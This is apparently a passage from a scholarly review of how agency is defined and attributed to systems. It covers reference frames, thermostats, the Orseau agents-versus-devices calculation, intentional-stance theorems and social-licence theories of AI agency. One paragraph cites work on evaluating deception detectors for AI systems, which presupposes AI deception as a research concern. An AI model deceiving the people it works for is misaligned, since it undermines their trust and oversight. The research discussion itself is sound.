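Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices in a reference frame "arbitrary", but having to make a choice doesn't make it arbitrary. The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where speed also depends on the frame. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her speed is 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are equally correct, and neither is a matter of opinion. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other, and observers in both frames will agree on whether she reaches the buffet before the next station.

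Nobody has a comparable rule for agency. Knowing that a thermostat is an agent in one frame gives us no general way to calculate whether it is an agent in another. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim, and they leave both to later work. Until someone finds such a rule, agency could turn out to be like speed, or more like constellations, which different cultures draw differently and which can't be calculated from one another.

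In a few cases, the verdicts of different frames are connected. A program that changes how it responds to a given input must also sometimes change its output, so anything that adapts by the first, stricter criterion also adapts by the second. This connection is much weaker than the one between speeds, which physicists can convert from one frame to another.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent relative to several choices the observer makes, such as which differences between states to ignore and how far ahead to look. It denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices specify what the observer is studying, and it compares systems only when the choices are the same. This ensures that researchers who make the same choices will get the same result, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer those choices to others.

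*Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (Evans, 2025) describes an idea from the philosopher Jenann Ismael that may be part of the reason. People divide the world into causes and effects for practical purposes, according to what they can know and use. But the world has a "frame-invariant" structure, which determines what would happen under different circumstances regardless of how anyone divides it up. For example, cutting the radio link to a bomb-disposal robot will leave its operator without control, whether or not we count him as part of the same system.

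An observer can therefore choose a frame badly, for instance by drawing the boundary around the robot and leaving out the soldier whose aims explain its path. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might select frames by how well they predict or explain. If that is right, the choice isn't arbitrary, although it may still depend on what the observer wants to explain.

### Thermostats in two classes

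*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, by Brett Kagan and colleagues, rejects frame-dependence in a footnote. They object that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They are right that agency would no longer belong to the system alone, but it could still be objective. A car's speed relative to the road doesn't belong to the car alone either, yet it is a fact that doesn't change when someone chooses a different frame.

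Kagan and colleagues propose classifying systems by how they process information. In a *Class I* system, the output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus random noise. The factor may change over time but never depends on the input, so anyone who knows the factor can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise. A *Class II* system transforms its input irreversibly, and its response can depend on past inputs, but the operation stays the same. In a *Class III* system, the operation itself changes as a result of the system's earlier responses. The paper presents being in Class III as a necessary condition for agency, not a complete definition, so a Class III system need not be an agent.

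The researchers simulated a device for each class. For Class II they used a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. For Class III they added a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity to its recent activity. They applied the same repeating signal to both devices and plotted each one's output against its input. The ordinary memristor's plot traced the same loop every cycle, while the adaptive one's loop gradually shifted.

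The paper gives "classical on/off thermostats" as its example for Class I, but it also lists "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II. "Bang-bang" is an engineering term for control that switches fully on or fully off, so these seem to be the same device. The paper doesn't explain why it puts them in different classes.

A thermostat belongs in Class II by the paper's own equations. It turns on the heating when the temperature crosses a threshold, and someone who knows only that the heating is on can't work out the exact temperature. McCarthy's thermostat even has a simple kind of memory, because at the right temperature the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too hot. The device that Kagan and colleagues simulated for Class I switches at regular intervals whatever its input, so it is more like a heater on a timer than a thermostat.

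Moving the thermostat to Class II would not make it an agent. The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more, because it determines what could be an agent, and it seems to depend on how one describes the device. The adaptive memristor changes its sensitivity according to a fixed rule. If one counts the sensitivity as part of the device's internal state, the device follows a fixed rule that takes account of its past, which is how the paper describes Class II. The paper likewise places the ordinary memristor in Class II because, although its resistance changes with experience, the law behind the change stays the same.

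To sort devices into these classes, one must therefore decide which changing quantities belong to the state and which to the operation. Barandiaran and colleagues left much the same decision to the modeller. It also explains why the noughts-and-crosses program counts as adaptive for someone watching its moves but not for its programmer. Kagan and colleagues could reply that the adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes much more slowly than the rest of its state, and that this is a fact about the device. That would be a sensible way to draw the line, but they would need to specify how much slower the change must be. A brain changes on many timescales at once, so there may be no obvious place to draw the line.

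## Calculating whether a system is better described as an agent

Dennett left observers to judge whether attributing beliefs and desires to a thing helps predict its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned that judgement into a calculation. Its program calculates the probability that a system is an agent from what the system did. Later work proved that every possible behaviour suits some goal, so we need to be careful in saying what such a calculation detects.

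### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues contrast agents with *devices*. Describing a system as a device means stating how it responds to each input. Describing it as an agent means naming a goal and assuming that the system usually does whatever serves that goal best. Both descriptions can apply to the same system. One of their examples is AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go-playing program that takes in a position and outputs a move. It is purely reactive because it doesn't look ahead. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent only requires giving it the goal of winning at Go.

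A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola.

The calculation compares the two descriptions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the system received the inputs *x* and responded with the outputs *y*. Then

*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*) / (*M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*) + *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*))

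Here *M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system would have produced those outputs if it were an agent, and *M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability if it were a device. The program assigns the two possibilities equal starting probabilities, which cancel out of the formula.

There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so each of these quantities is a weighted average:

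*M*<sub>d</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *w*<sub>*d*</sub> *d*(*y* | *x*)

*M*<sub>g</sub>(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *w*<sub>*u*</sub> π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

In the first line, *d* is a device, *d*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it would produce the outputs, and *w*<sub>*d*</sub> is the weight the observer gives it before seeing anything. In the second, *u* is a goal, π<sub>*u*</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that something pursuing that goal would produce the outputs, and *w*<sub>*u*</sub> is the goal's weight. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so an observer who allows for many devices must give most of them little weight.

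### Four balloons in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small maze containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the four balloons, and each gets a weight of a quarter. The program uses the layout of the maze to calculate which moves follow a shortest route to each balloon. It allows for mistakes by assuming that the triangle makes a best move towards its goal with a fixed but unknown probability. If there is always exactly one best move and the triangle has made it all *n* times so far, the program calculates a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will do so again.

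If the triangle is a device, it responds only to its own last move and to what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses in each, or 4<sup>24</sup> (nearly 300 trillion) possible rules. The program learns the rule as it goes along. If the triangle has been in a situation *N* times and moved left on *n* of them, the program assigns a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 4) to it moving left the next time. Each response therefore has a probability of one in four the first time a situation occurs. If the triangle always responds in the same way, the probability of that response rises to two in five the second time and a half the third time.

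The table gives the scores for four of the paths. Each score is a *negative log likelihood*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a description gave the path. Lower scores are better, and a description that scores 1 lower than the other gave the path about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
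| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| In circles, 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 | almost 0 |
| Random, 100 moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The scores for the straight run differ by 6.85, so the path is e<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940, times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. Since the odds were even at the start, the device description now has a probability of about 0.001. The roundabout route took 66 moves when 36 would have been enough, but the triangle still counts as an agent because the blue balloon is hard to reach.

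For the random moves, the device description is ahead by 2.47. Since e<sup>2.47</sup> is about 12, the agent description gets a probability of about one in thirteen, or 0.08. Giving each direction a one-in-four chance on every move would score 138.63, which is better than either description. The program's two probabilities must add up to 1, so a probability of 0.92 for "device" can mean only that the device description was slightly less bad, not that the triangle is probably following a rule.

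### A triangle that changes its mind

In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. Describing the triangle as a device scores 64.49. Describing it as an agent with a single goal scores 92.14, because many of its moves would be bad whichever balloon it wanted. Describing it as an agent that can change its goal scores 30.30.

Two observers who watch the same path and use Bayes' rule correctly can therefore reach opposite conclusions. One who assumes that agents never change their minds should conclude that the triangle is a device, at odds of about a trillion to one, while one who allows for changes of mind should conclude that it is an agent, at odds of about 700 trillion to one.

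The second observer penalizes explanations in which the triangle changes goals. After *t* moves, it assigns a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to the triangle switching to another goal and *t*/(*t* + 1) to it keeping its current one. Without this penalty, one could explain a great deal of aimless wandering as a series of goal changes. Orseau and colleagues conclude that something can switch goals and still count as an agent, as long as it does so rarely.

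The disagreement ends if the first observer adds the changeable agent to her list, because it predicted the path far better than either of her options. But an observer can also add more devices. The devices in the maze remember only their last move, so none of them could follow an instruction like "go to the end of the corridor, then come back". A device with more memory might predict the path even better than the changeable agent did.

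The list of goals is also incomplete. In another run, the triangle follows the walls, turning whenever it meets one, and Orseau and colleagues judge it to be a device. They admit that one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls is not among the four goals, so the program never compared it with the rule.

The calculation makes the pragmatic claim precise by comparing how well an agent description and its rivals predict what a system does. It is relational because its result depends on which devices and goals an observer considers and how she weights them. Once she has made those choices, her feelings about the triangle don't affect the result. Orseau and colleagues did not mean it as a model of human psychology, and they leave open how well it matches people's judgements.

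### A goal for every behaviour

Restricting the triangle to four goals hides a problem that appears when an observer may attribute any goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that an observer knows exactly how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. She then tries to interpret the system as having beliefs and a goal. The beliefs are represented by an imagined environment, which needn't resemble the real one. A success may or may not occur at each step in this environment, and the goal is for at least one to occur. Her interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to achieve the goal in the imagined environment.

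Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because the observer can always say that the system believes it is in an environment where success never occurs. All behaviours then have zero chance of success, so whatever the system does is as good as anything else it could have done.

Requiring the system's behaviour to be the *only* best one does not exclude such cases if the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the system always responds in the same way to the same history of inputs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic behaviour is the only best one for some combination of goal and environment.

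The proof constructs an environment to fit the system's actual behaviour. At each step, the chance of success is 3/4 if every earlier action matched that behaviour, and zero otherwise. A system that always matches it will eventually succeed, because its chance of having failed every time is 1/4 after one step, 1/16 after two and 1/64 after three, and keeps shrinking towards zero. A system whose first action differs has only one chance to succeed, so it fails with probability 1/4. If its third action is the first to differ, it fails with probability 1/64. The environment's signals to the system are random, so every possible signal has some chance of occurring. Any other behaviour therefore has some chance of failing, and only the actual behaviour succeeds with probability 1.

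In effect, the observer says the system believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. The observer can interpret Dennett's lectern this way by saying that it wants only to stay where it is. The observer can do the same for the triangle running in circles by saying it believes that leaving the circle would make it fail.

Random behaviour can never be the only best option. Suppose a system tosses a coin to choose between two courses of action. Its chance of success is the average of the chances for the two courses, so at least one of them must do at least as well as tossing the coin. The theorem therefore separates deterministic from random behaviour. This is not the intended distinction between agents and other systems, since a clock is deterministic and a person may not be.

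McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour, and name *Agents and Devices* as one such attempt. The theorem shows that if agents are the systems that do the best thing for some goal, their behaviour need not have any special features that a test could detect.

McGregor and colleagues also disagree with Orseau and colleagues about what is being compared. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare "agent" and "device" as rival hypotheses, so the more probable one is, the less probable the other must be. McGregor and colleagues regard mechanisms and goals as two compatible kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. They seem to be right, since AlphaGo's network is a list of numbers even if the best way to predict its moves is to treat it as wanting to win. The 0.999 for the straight run is then better understood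 as a measure of how much better one description did than the other, rather than as the probability that the triangle belongs to one of two separate classes.

### Simple goals, and simple in which language

The theorem does not refute the calculation, however, because the calculation measures how well the goals on a weighted list predict the behaviour, not whether a suitable goal exists. The weights can favour simple goals. Dennett excluded the lectern on similar grounds, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes this kind of requirement to others who think that beliefs depend on interpretation.

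Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each description by its length. A device that takes ℓ bits to describe has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. They suggest the same kind of weighting for goals. This deals with the constructed goals, such as "move in exactly this circle or fail". Stating that goal requires specifying the circle, which already describes the triangle as a device, and adding "or fail" only makes the description longer. The goal "reach the magenta balloon" is short and doesn't list the moves, which the observer can work out from the maze.

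But the number of bits depends on the programming language. Suppose a goal takes 20 bits to describe in one language, and a rule that predicts the same behaviour takes 30. The goal then gets 2<sup>10</sup> (about a thousand) times the weight of the rule. Another language might have a built-in command that shortens the rule to 15 bits but leaves the goal at 20, so the rule would get 32 times the weight of the goal. If both predict every move equally well, watching the system longer won't change these odds.

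Orseau and colleagues say that an observer's initial bias "quickly vanishes with evidence". This is true of her predictions, because any two general-purpose languages can translate each other's programs, and the length of the translator matters less as the evidence grows. But her conclusion about whether the system is an agent may still depend on the language, because a difference of a few bits can decide it and a translator may be much longer than that.

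If any program can count as a device, then so can "find the shortest route to the magenta balloon and take the next step along it", which does everything the agent does. Its description needs to be longer than the agent's only by the length of the route-finding part, so the agent description's advantage can never be larger than that. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider weights that also penalise devices for computing time. But agent descriptions are not penalised for the computing time that planning takes, and they point out that "everything may look like an agent" if the penalty on devices is too large. To counter this, they suggest penalising goals more heavily too, for example by using 2<sup>−2ℓ</sup> for the weight of a goal.

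The 2 in that exponent could be a different number. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) writes the weight in a more general form, 2<sup>−λℓ</sup>, where someone has to choose the constant λ. A large λ makes fewer things look like agents, and nothing about the triangle shows what λ should be.

The verdict is not arbitrary in every case. If a device description is millions of bits longer than a description of its goal that predicts the behaviour equally well, no ordinary change of language will reverse the result. AlphaGo's network may be such a case, but no one has done the calculation. Predicting the network's behaviour from its goal would also take skill at Go, just as predicting a chess computer takes skill at chess. For a thermostat, however, the two descriptions are so close in length that the choice of language could easily decide the verdict.

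McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet determine which of the permissible interpretations is better. They suspect that the answer involves the limits on what a system can do. In one of their examples, a driver must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits, but she has no memory, so she can't tell whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she leaves at the first exit, and if she never does, she misses the second. If she turns off with probability *p* at each exit, her chance of success is (1 − *p*)*p*, which is highest, at one in four, when *p* is a half. Her single best strategy is therefore to toss a coin at each exit. An observer who knew she had no memory could see why she tosses a coin, which would otherwise look aimless.

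### Wanting green and believing it is over there

An observer also has to rely largely on simplicity to decide which goal an agent has. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, it may want that balloon, or it may want the green one and mistakenly believe that the green one is there. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem in their maze by assuming that the triangle knows where everything is. Without that assumption, an observer has to work out the triangle's beliefs and goal together, as Dennett acknowledged.

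More observation helps up to a point. If the triangle sees someone swap the balloons and then goes to the other place, the mistaken belief becomes less plausible. But McGregor and colleagues find that many combinations of goal and belief fit even when the observer already knows how the system would respond to everything. They also point out that their method can't distinguish believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

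McGregor and colleagues define the goal as succeeding at least once, which leads to a stranger example. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a system has already succeeded and is now in a room where pressing button A would bring a second success. Otherwise, it is in a room that looks the same to it, where pressing button B would bring its first. It should press B, because a second success doesn't count towards the goal. Someone watching could say either that the system thinks it has probably succeeded already and is making sure, or that it is certain it hasn't succeeded yet. McGregor and colleagues prove that the second kind of interpretation always remains permissible as the system receives new information, unless there are certain limits on what the system can do, such as a lack of memory.

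*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses the same problem in AI research. If we can assume that a dog wants food, its behavior tells us something about where it believes the food is. With an AI system, researchers are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and they need to know what it believes before they can say that it deceived anyone. The paper adds that there may be no fact about which of several similar beliefs a system has, though it doesn't conclude that beliefs are meaningless.

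In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and conclude that nobody can objectively measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. They mainly criticize the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a system by how well its decisions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a particular goal. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random counts as the best way to look for cheese. This is the earlier case of an environment without success, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote that the measure gives such a mouse a score of zero.

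Their other examples are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the observer has to decide how finely to distinguish these goals before measuring. They conclude that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but the fit is still a fact, since anyone who applies the formula to the straight run with the same goals, devices and weights will get 0.999.

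*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on such problems, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as an open problem. The aim is to find definitions that would let researchers measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or show that it has none.

### Looking inside

Another approach starts from a system's internal states instead of its behaviour. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes an interpretation that assigns a belief to each internal state. Whenever an input moves the system from one state to another, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and the input, though the beliefs don't have to be true.

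One of their examples is a counter that goes up by 1 when it receives one signal and down by 1 when it receives another. Call the signals heads and tails. One can interpret the counter as working out which of two coins is producing them, one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands tails three times in four. Each head makes the first coin three times as likely relative to the second. If the counter shows *k*, the probability it assigns to the first coin is therefore

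1 / (1 + 3<sup>−*k*</sup>)

The attributed belief is 0.5 when the counter shows 0, 0.75 when it shows 1 and 0.9 when it shows 2. The counter only adds and subtracts, yet the attributed beliefs always change exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

Other interpretations of the same counter work just as well. If the coins land on their favoured side nine times in ten, each head multiplies the odds by nine, and a reading of 1 means a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.75. Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's internal workings can't settle which interpretation is correct, but they leave open that its designer's intentions or evolutionary history might.

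This method excludes some interpretations. Suppose a machine has a finite number of states, and any input might take it from any state to any state. Bayes' rule allows only one new belief for a given old belief and input, so a consistent interpretation must assign the same belief to every state the machine might end up in, which here means all of them. Whether a system can have beliefs that change therefore depends partly on how it works.

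Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to choose actions to earn a reward without seeing the full state of the world. Biehl and Virgo count a machine as an agent, under a given interpretation, if its attributed beliefs follow Bayes' rule and it always takes the best action given those beliefs and an attributed reward. Their method checks whether an agent description is consistent with how the machine works. They contrast it with the method of Orseau and colleagues, which checks whether an agent description predicts better than another description. A person who reasons even slightly badly would fail Biehl and Virgo's standard.

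Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that applies to much simpler systems. They call a system a *good regulator* if, from a suitable starting point, it and its surroundings stay for ever within some set of good states. An observer can interpret any good regulator as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings. These beliefs only rule out some possibilities and needn't involve probabilities.

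For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room gets one degree warmer each minute while the heating is on and one degree cooler while it is off. The thermostat turns the heating off at 25 and on at 19. If it starts correctly, the room is between 19 and 24 degrees whenever the heating is on, and between 20 and 25 whenever it is off. According to the theorem, those two ranges are the thermostat's only beliefs, and each rules out a single temperature.

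A doorstop can be interpreted as having only one belief, because it has only one state, and that belief never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues think it isn't necessarily a good idea to take this interpretation seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue and witness. They suggest that what matters is how closely a system's state is intertwined with its surroundings, but they don't offer a measure of this. They also emphasise that the observer chooses the system's boundary, its goal and how it is supposed to pursue that goal, much like the choices that make up a reference frame.

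Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal in practice either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't store their goals in any recognisable form, but the evidence is weak because the two tasks used different data. Running each network on examples from both tasks might have revealed which one it had learned.

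### Who moved the triangle

None of these models has a variable for operational autonomy. The formula for the triangle uses the number of moves only to measure how much evidence the observer has, so ten moves followed by a pause for instructions count the same as ten moves without one. McGregor and colleagues consider only how a system would respond to its inputs, which could be orders from an operator or readings from a sensor.

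The triangle had no autonomy. Orseau and colleagues built the simulator so that the experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. The calculation gives the straight run a probability of 0.999 whether the triangle plans its own route or a person chooses every step. It shows that wanting the magenta balloon is a good explanation of the path, but not whether the triangle or the person wanted it. Similarly, the path of a bomb-disposal robot alone can't show whether the goal is the robot's or the soldier's.

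These models come closest to operational autonomy when they require a good regulator to keep things within the good states indefinitely, without help from anything outside the system and its surroundings. A doorstop can meet that requirement for as long as the door presses against it.

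## Agency as a standing granted by society and law

A single observer can decide that a triangle in a maze is an agent, but some actions count as actions only because a community accepts them. A cat that knocks a bishop onto the best possible square of a chessboard hasn't made a move, while a player who puts it there has, because chess players accept her as someone who can make one. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, build a general theory on this kind of acceptance. They define agency as a social status, a "socially granted license to issue actions", rather than an inherent quality of a system. People grant this licence in their everyday practices and keep monitoring how its holder uses it.

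Like Dennett's theory, this one makes agency depend on an interpreter, but here the interpreter is a community. The abilities people attribute to a thing and its relative power in social networks determine whether it is an agent and where it falls in a matrix of agent types. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025) explains the most important contrast. A *weak agent* is something people interpret as having intentions. A *strong agent* can also determine what other agents may do in some field. In art, for example, established artists, critics and collectors are strong agents because they decide which works count as art and who counts as an artist.

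### Chess engines, from weak to strong

Anicker applies the theory to chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and recommend moves. He collected 271 hours of commentary (2.2 million words) on elite tournaments between 2013 and 2024. Commentators used the language of minds throughout. They most often said that an engine or computer "says" something (158 times), but also that it "thinks" (17), "likes" (16), "wants" (8) or "believes" (6) something.

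These counts are weaker evidence than they look. People also say that a clock says half past four, so "says" need not attribute a mind. The other four verbs occur 47 times in total, about once every six hours. Anicker takes a better argument from Dennett, that someone playing against an engine can hardly avoid treating it as having a goal and a plan.

The engines gained authority over the years. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he suspected that a human had secretly helped it. This was plausible because engines calculated very well but judged long-term strategy badly, so a grandmaster could still have improved their play. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and its successors soon had nothing left to learn from people. One former challenger for the world title recalled in 2024 that about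 ten years earlier he would have taken on a supercomputer with just his own knowledge and an ordinary laptop, but he no longer thought his help would make much difference.

Players now measure the "accuracy" of a game by how closely the moves match an engine's choices, and they define a blunder as a large drop in the engine's evaluation. Commentators who admire a move that the engine rejects tend to call it good "practically speaking". Anicker concludes that engines have gone from weak to strong agents and are now the only strong agents in judging moves.

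This seems to give the engines too much credit. A photo-finish image settles who won a race, but nobody thinks the camera is an agent. Anicker can reply that people interpret engines, but not cameras, as having intentions. But people still decide how much authority an engine has to judge moves, and they can change it. Since 2014, chess broadcasts have usually hidden the engine's recommended moves and shown only a bar indicating which side is ahead, because organisers want viewers to follow the players' thinking.

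The chess engines gained authority because they became better at chess and, in AlphaZero's case, because it did not rely on existing human knowledge. Operational autonomy played no part, since the engines still need someone to give them a position. If Anicker is right, a system's social standing can change completely while it remains just as dependent on someone to start it.

### Door-closers, weapons and lifts

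The French sociologist Bruno Latour required much less of an agent. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, quotes his definition of an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". Latour's example was the automatic door-closer, which did the job of a porter and also changed how people walked, because they had to get through before the door swung shut.

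Latour's definition depends on relations between things, but not on interpretation. The door-closer affects how people walk whether or not anyone regards it as an actor. The definition also does not distinguish acting from being acted upon. If the wind blows a man into a pool and he splashes the swimmers, both the wind and the man are actors, because both made a difference.

Schrape finds such a broad attribution of agency only partly fruitful and turns to a three-level scheme by the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. A door-closer is at the lowest level because it only causes changes. A satellite navigation system is at the middle level because it can choose between routes. Something is at the highest level when people can explain what it does by its intentions. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer allow that machines might reach any of these levels and leave it to research to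 find out when machines do.

Another objection to Latour is political. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned that attributing agency to non-human things can deflect attention from human power. For example, someone who says that the door-closer replaced the porter may leave out the owner, who installed it to save the porter's wages.

Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber had a similar concern about autonomous weapons and extended it from agency to autonomy. They regard both as effects of how people describe and arrange humans and machines. In a passage that Timaite and Castelle quote, they deny that autonomy is "an intrinsic capacity of an entity". Calling a weapon autonomous, for instance, makes it easy to overlook the people who decided what it should treat as a target.

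A machine's autonomy depends on more than the machine. An automatic lift can run all day without an operator because it has a shaft to guide it, passengers to press its buttons and engineers to inspect it. The same cabin and motor in the middle of a field could do nothing. This complicates the contrast between agency as a relation and autonomy as a property. But it does not make operational autonomy a matter of interpretation, because a lift in a working shaft will run without an operator whatever its passengers think of it.

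### Social agency by degrees

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) take a position between the licence theory and a strict property definition. They argue that agency has several dimensions, comes in degrees and varies with context. They reject what they call the threshold model, in which a single criterion or set of criteria separates agents from everything else. They count a system as a *social* agent if it responds to social norms and can intervene autonomously in ways that affect how people deal with one another, and they think some AI systems already meet both conditions.

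One of their examples is Duet, an assistant Google announced for its video meetings, which could attend a meeting in a user's place and deliver his main points. His colleagues would have to decide whether to tolerate talking to his proxy. If everyone sent a proxy, there would no longer be a meeting in the usual sense.

For Symons and Abumusab, context affects how much social agency a system has, but the agency still belongs to the system, so people can be wrong about it. They think common sense is too crude to detect when a chatbot seems more human than it is, and they expect mistakes to become more common because companies can profit from such chatbots. The licence theory has more trouble describing these mistakes. If a whole community accepts a chatbot's output as the chatbot's own action, the chatbot has the licence, however the company obtained it.

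However, their criterion is hard to apply because it depends mostly on whether the system responds to norms. Affecting people's dealings is not enough, since a power cut also changes a video meeting. A chatbot that apologises for interrupting could be responding to a norm, or just producing the kind of text its makers trained it to produce. Their description of social agents also still includes autonomy, so their account doesn't separate agency from autonomy as sharply as the licence theory does.

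### How AI researchers define agents

Timaite and Castelle object that Symons and Abumusab still treat agency as something an individual has. They see agency as a status that emerges from social interaction and depends on who has to answer for what. They argue that AI researchers have mostly ignored this. To show it, they searched for widely cited papers on AI agents, followed the citations, and selected definitions they considered exemplary.

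One comparison of six definitions of agency from the 1990s uses a scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. *Flexibility* means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. *Accountability* means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. All six definitions include control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation, and only his includes any element of accountability, namely duty.

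Timaite and Castelle's table compares six hand-picked definitions, which can't show what a whole field believes. The table leaves out Shoham's relational definition, and a different selection would have looked less one-sided. It also classifies Russell and Norvig's definition as purely individual, despite the words "can be viewed as". The comparison still supports the narrower claim that influential definitions of AI agents contain very little about who is answerable.

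Timaite and Castelle go further and call the usual view of agency in AI research incoherent. By their own account, though, this is true only if accountability is fundamental to the concept of agency. Someone who studies foxes could reject that condition, because a fox that steals a hen has done something even though nobody can ask it to justify itself. Researchers who leave out accountability may be using a different concept of agency.

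They also dismiss talk of AI systems' "increasing agency" as nonsensical. Their main target is the paper *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, and they quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". This dismissal is too strong even on their own theory. They accept that people increasingly attribute agency to AI systems, and a social licence can broaden, as a driver's does when she passes the test for lorries. Their theory does imply that nobody could detect such an increase by examining a model's parameters alone. It also implies that two people could disagree about the same chatbot's agency, as the participants in Anicker and Flaßhoff's experiment did, without either missing a fact about the program.

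### Wording and blame

Timaite and Castelle warn that if a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product instead of the company when something goes wrong. In one version of this, which they call "agency washing", companies use legal personhood for AI to avoid liability.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) describes a similar danger, which it calls an *ethics sink*. Nobody is properly answerable for a harm, but people don't notice because they wrongly hold a machine responsible. Suppose a government office withdraws an AI system that wrongly stopped people's benefits. The public may feel that the office has punished the culprit, although withdrawal cannot deter a program and no official has had to explain anything.

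Petersen and Almor tested whether describing an AI as an agent moves responsibility in this way. They used answers from 122 students at the University of South Carolina, who read about Dr. A.I., a medical chatbot made by a company called Health A.I. The chatbot recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people were hospitalised and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100. The table gives the average ratings.

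| Who was responsible | Agent wording | Instrument wording |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages hardly differ, and the company's rating is slightly higher with the agent wording, whereas the warning implies it should be lower. Petersen and Almor consider averages a poor guide here because many ratings cluster at 0, 50 or 100, so they used a statistical model that also accounted for each student's reported experience with AI.

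With this model, they found that the agent wording made students with little experience hold the AI more responsible (*p* = 0.032), but didn't have this effect on students with more experience. They also report that the wording made students hold the company less responsible (*p* = 0.036), and that this effect was stronger among students with more experience (*p* = 0.015). Here *p* is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

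For blame to move from a company to its product, the same people would have to blame the product more and the company less. In this experiment the two effects were strongest in different groups. The results are also fragile, because they depend on a model in which the effect for the company runs in the opposite direction from the averages. Both versions of the story ended with families preparing to sue Health A.I., which may have reminded everyone that there was a company to blame.

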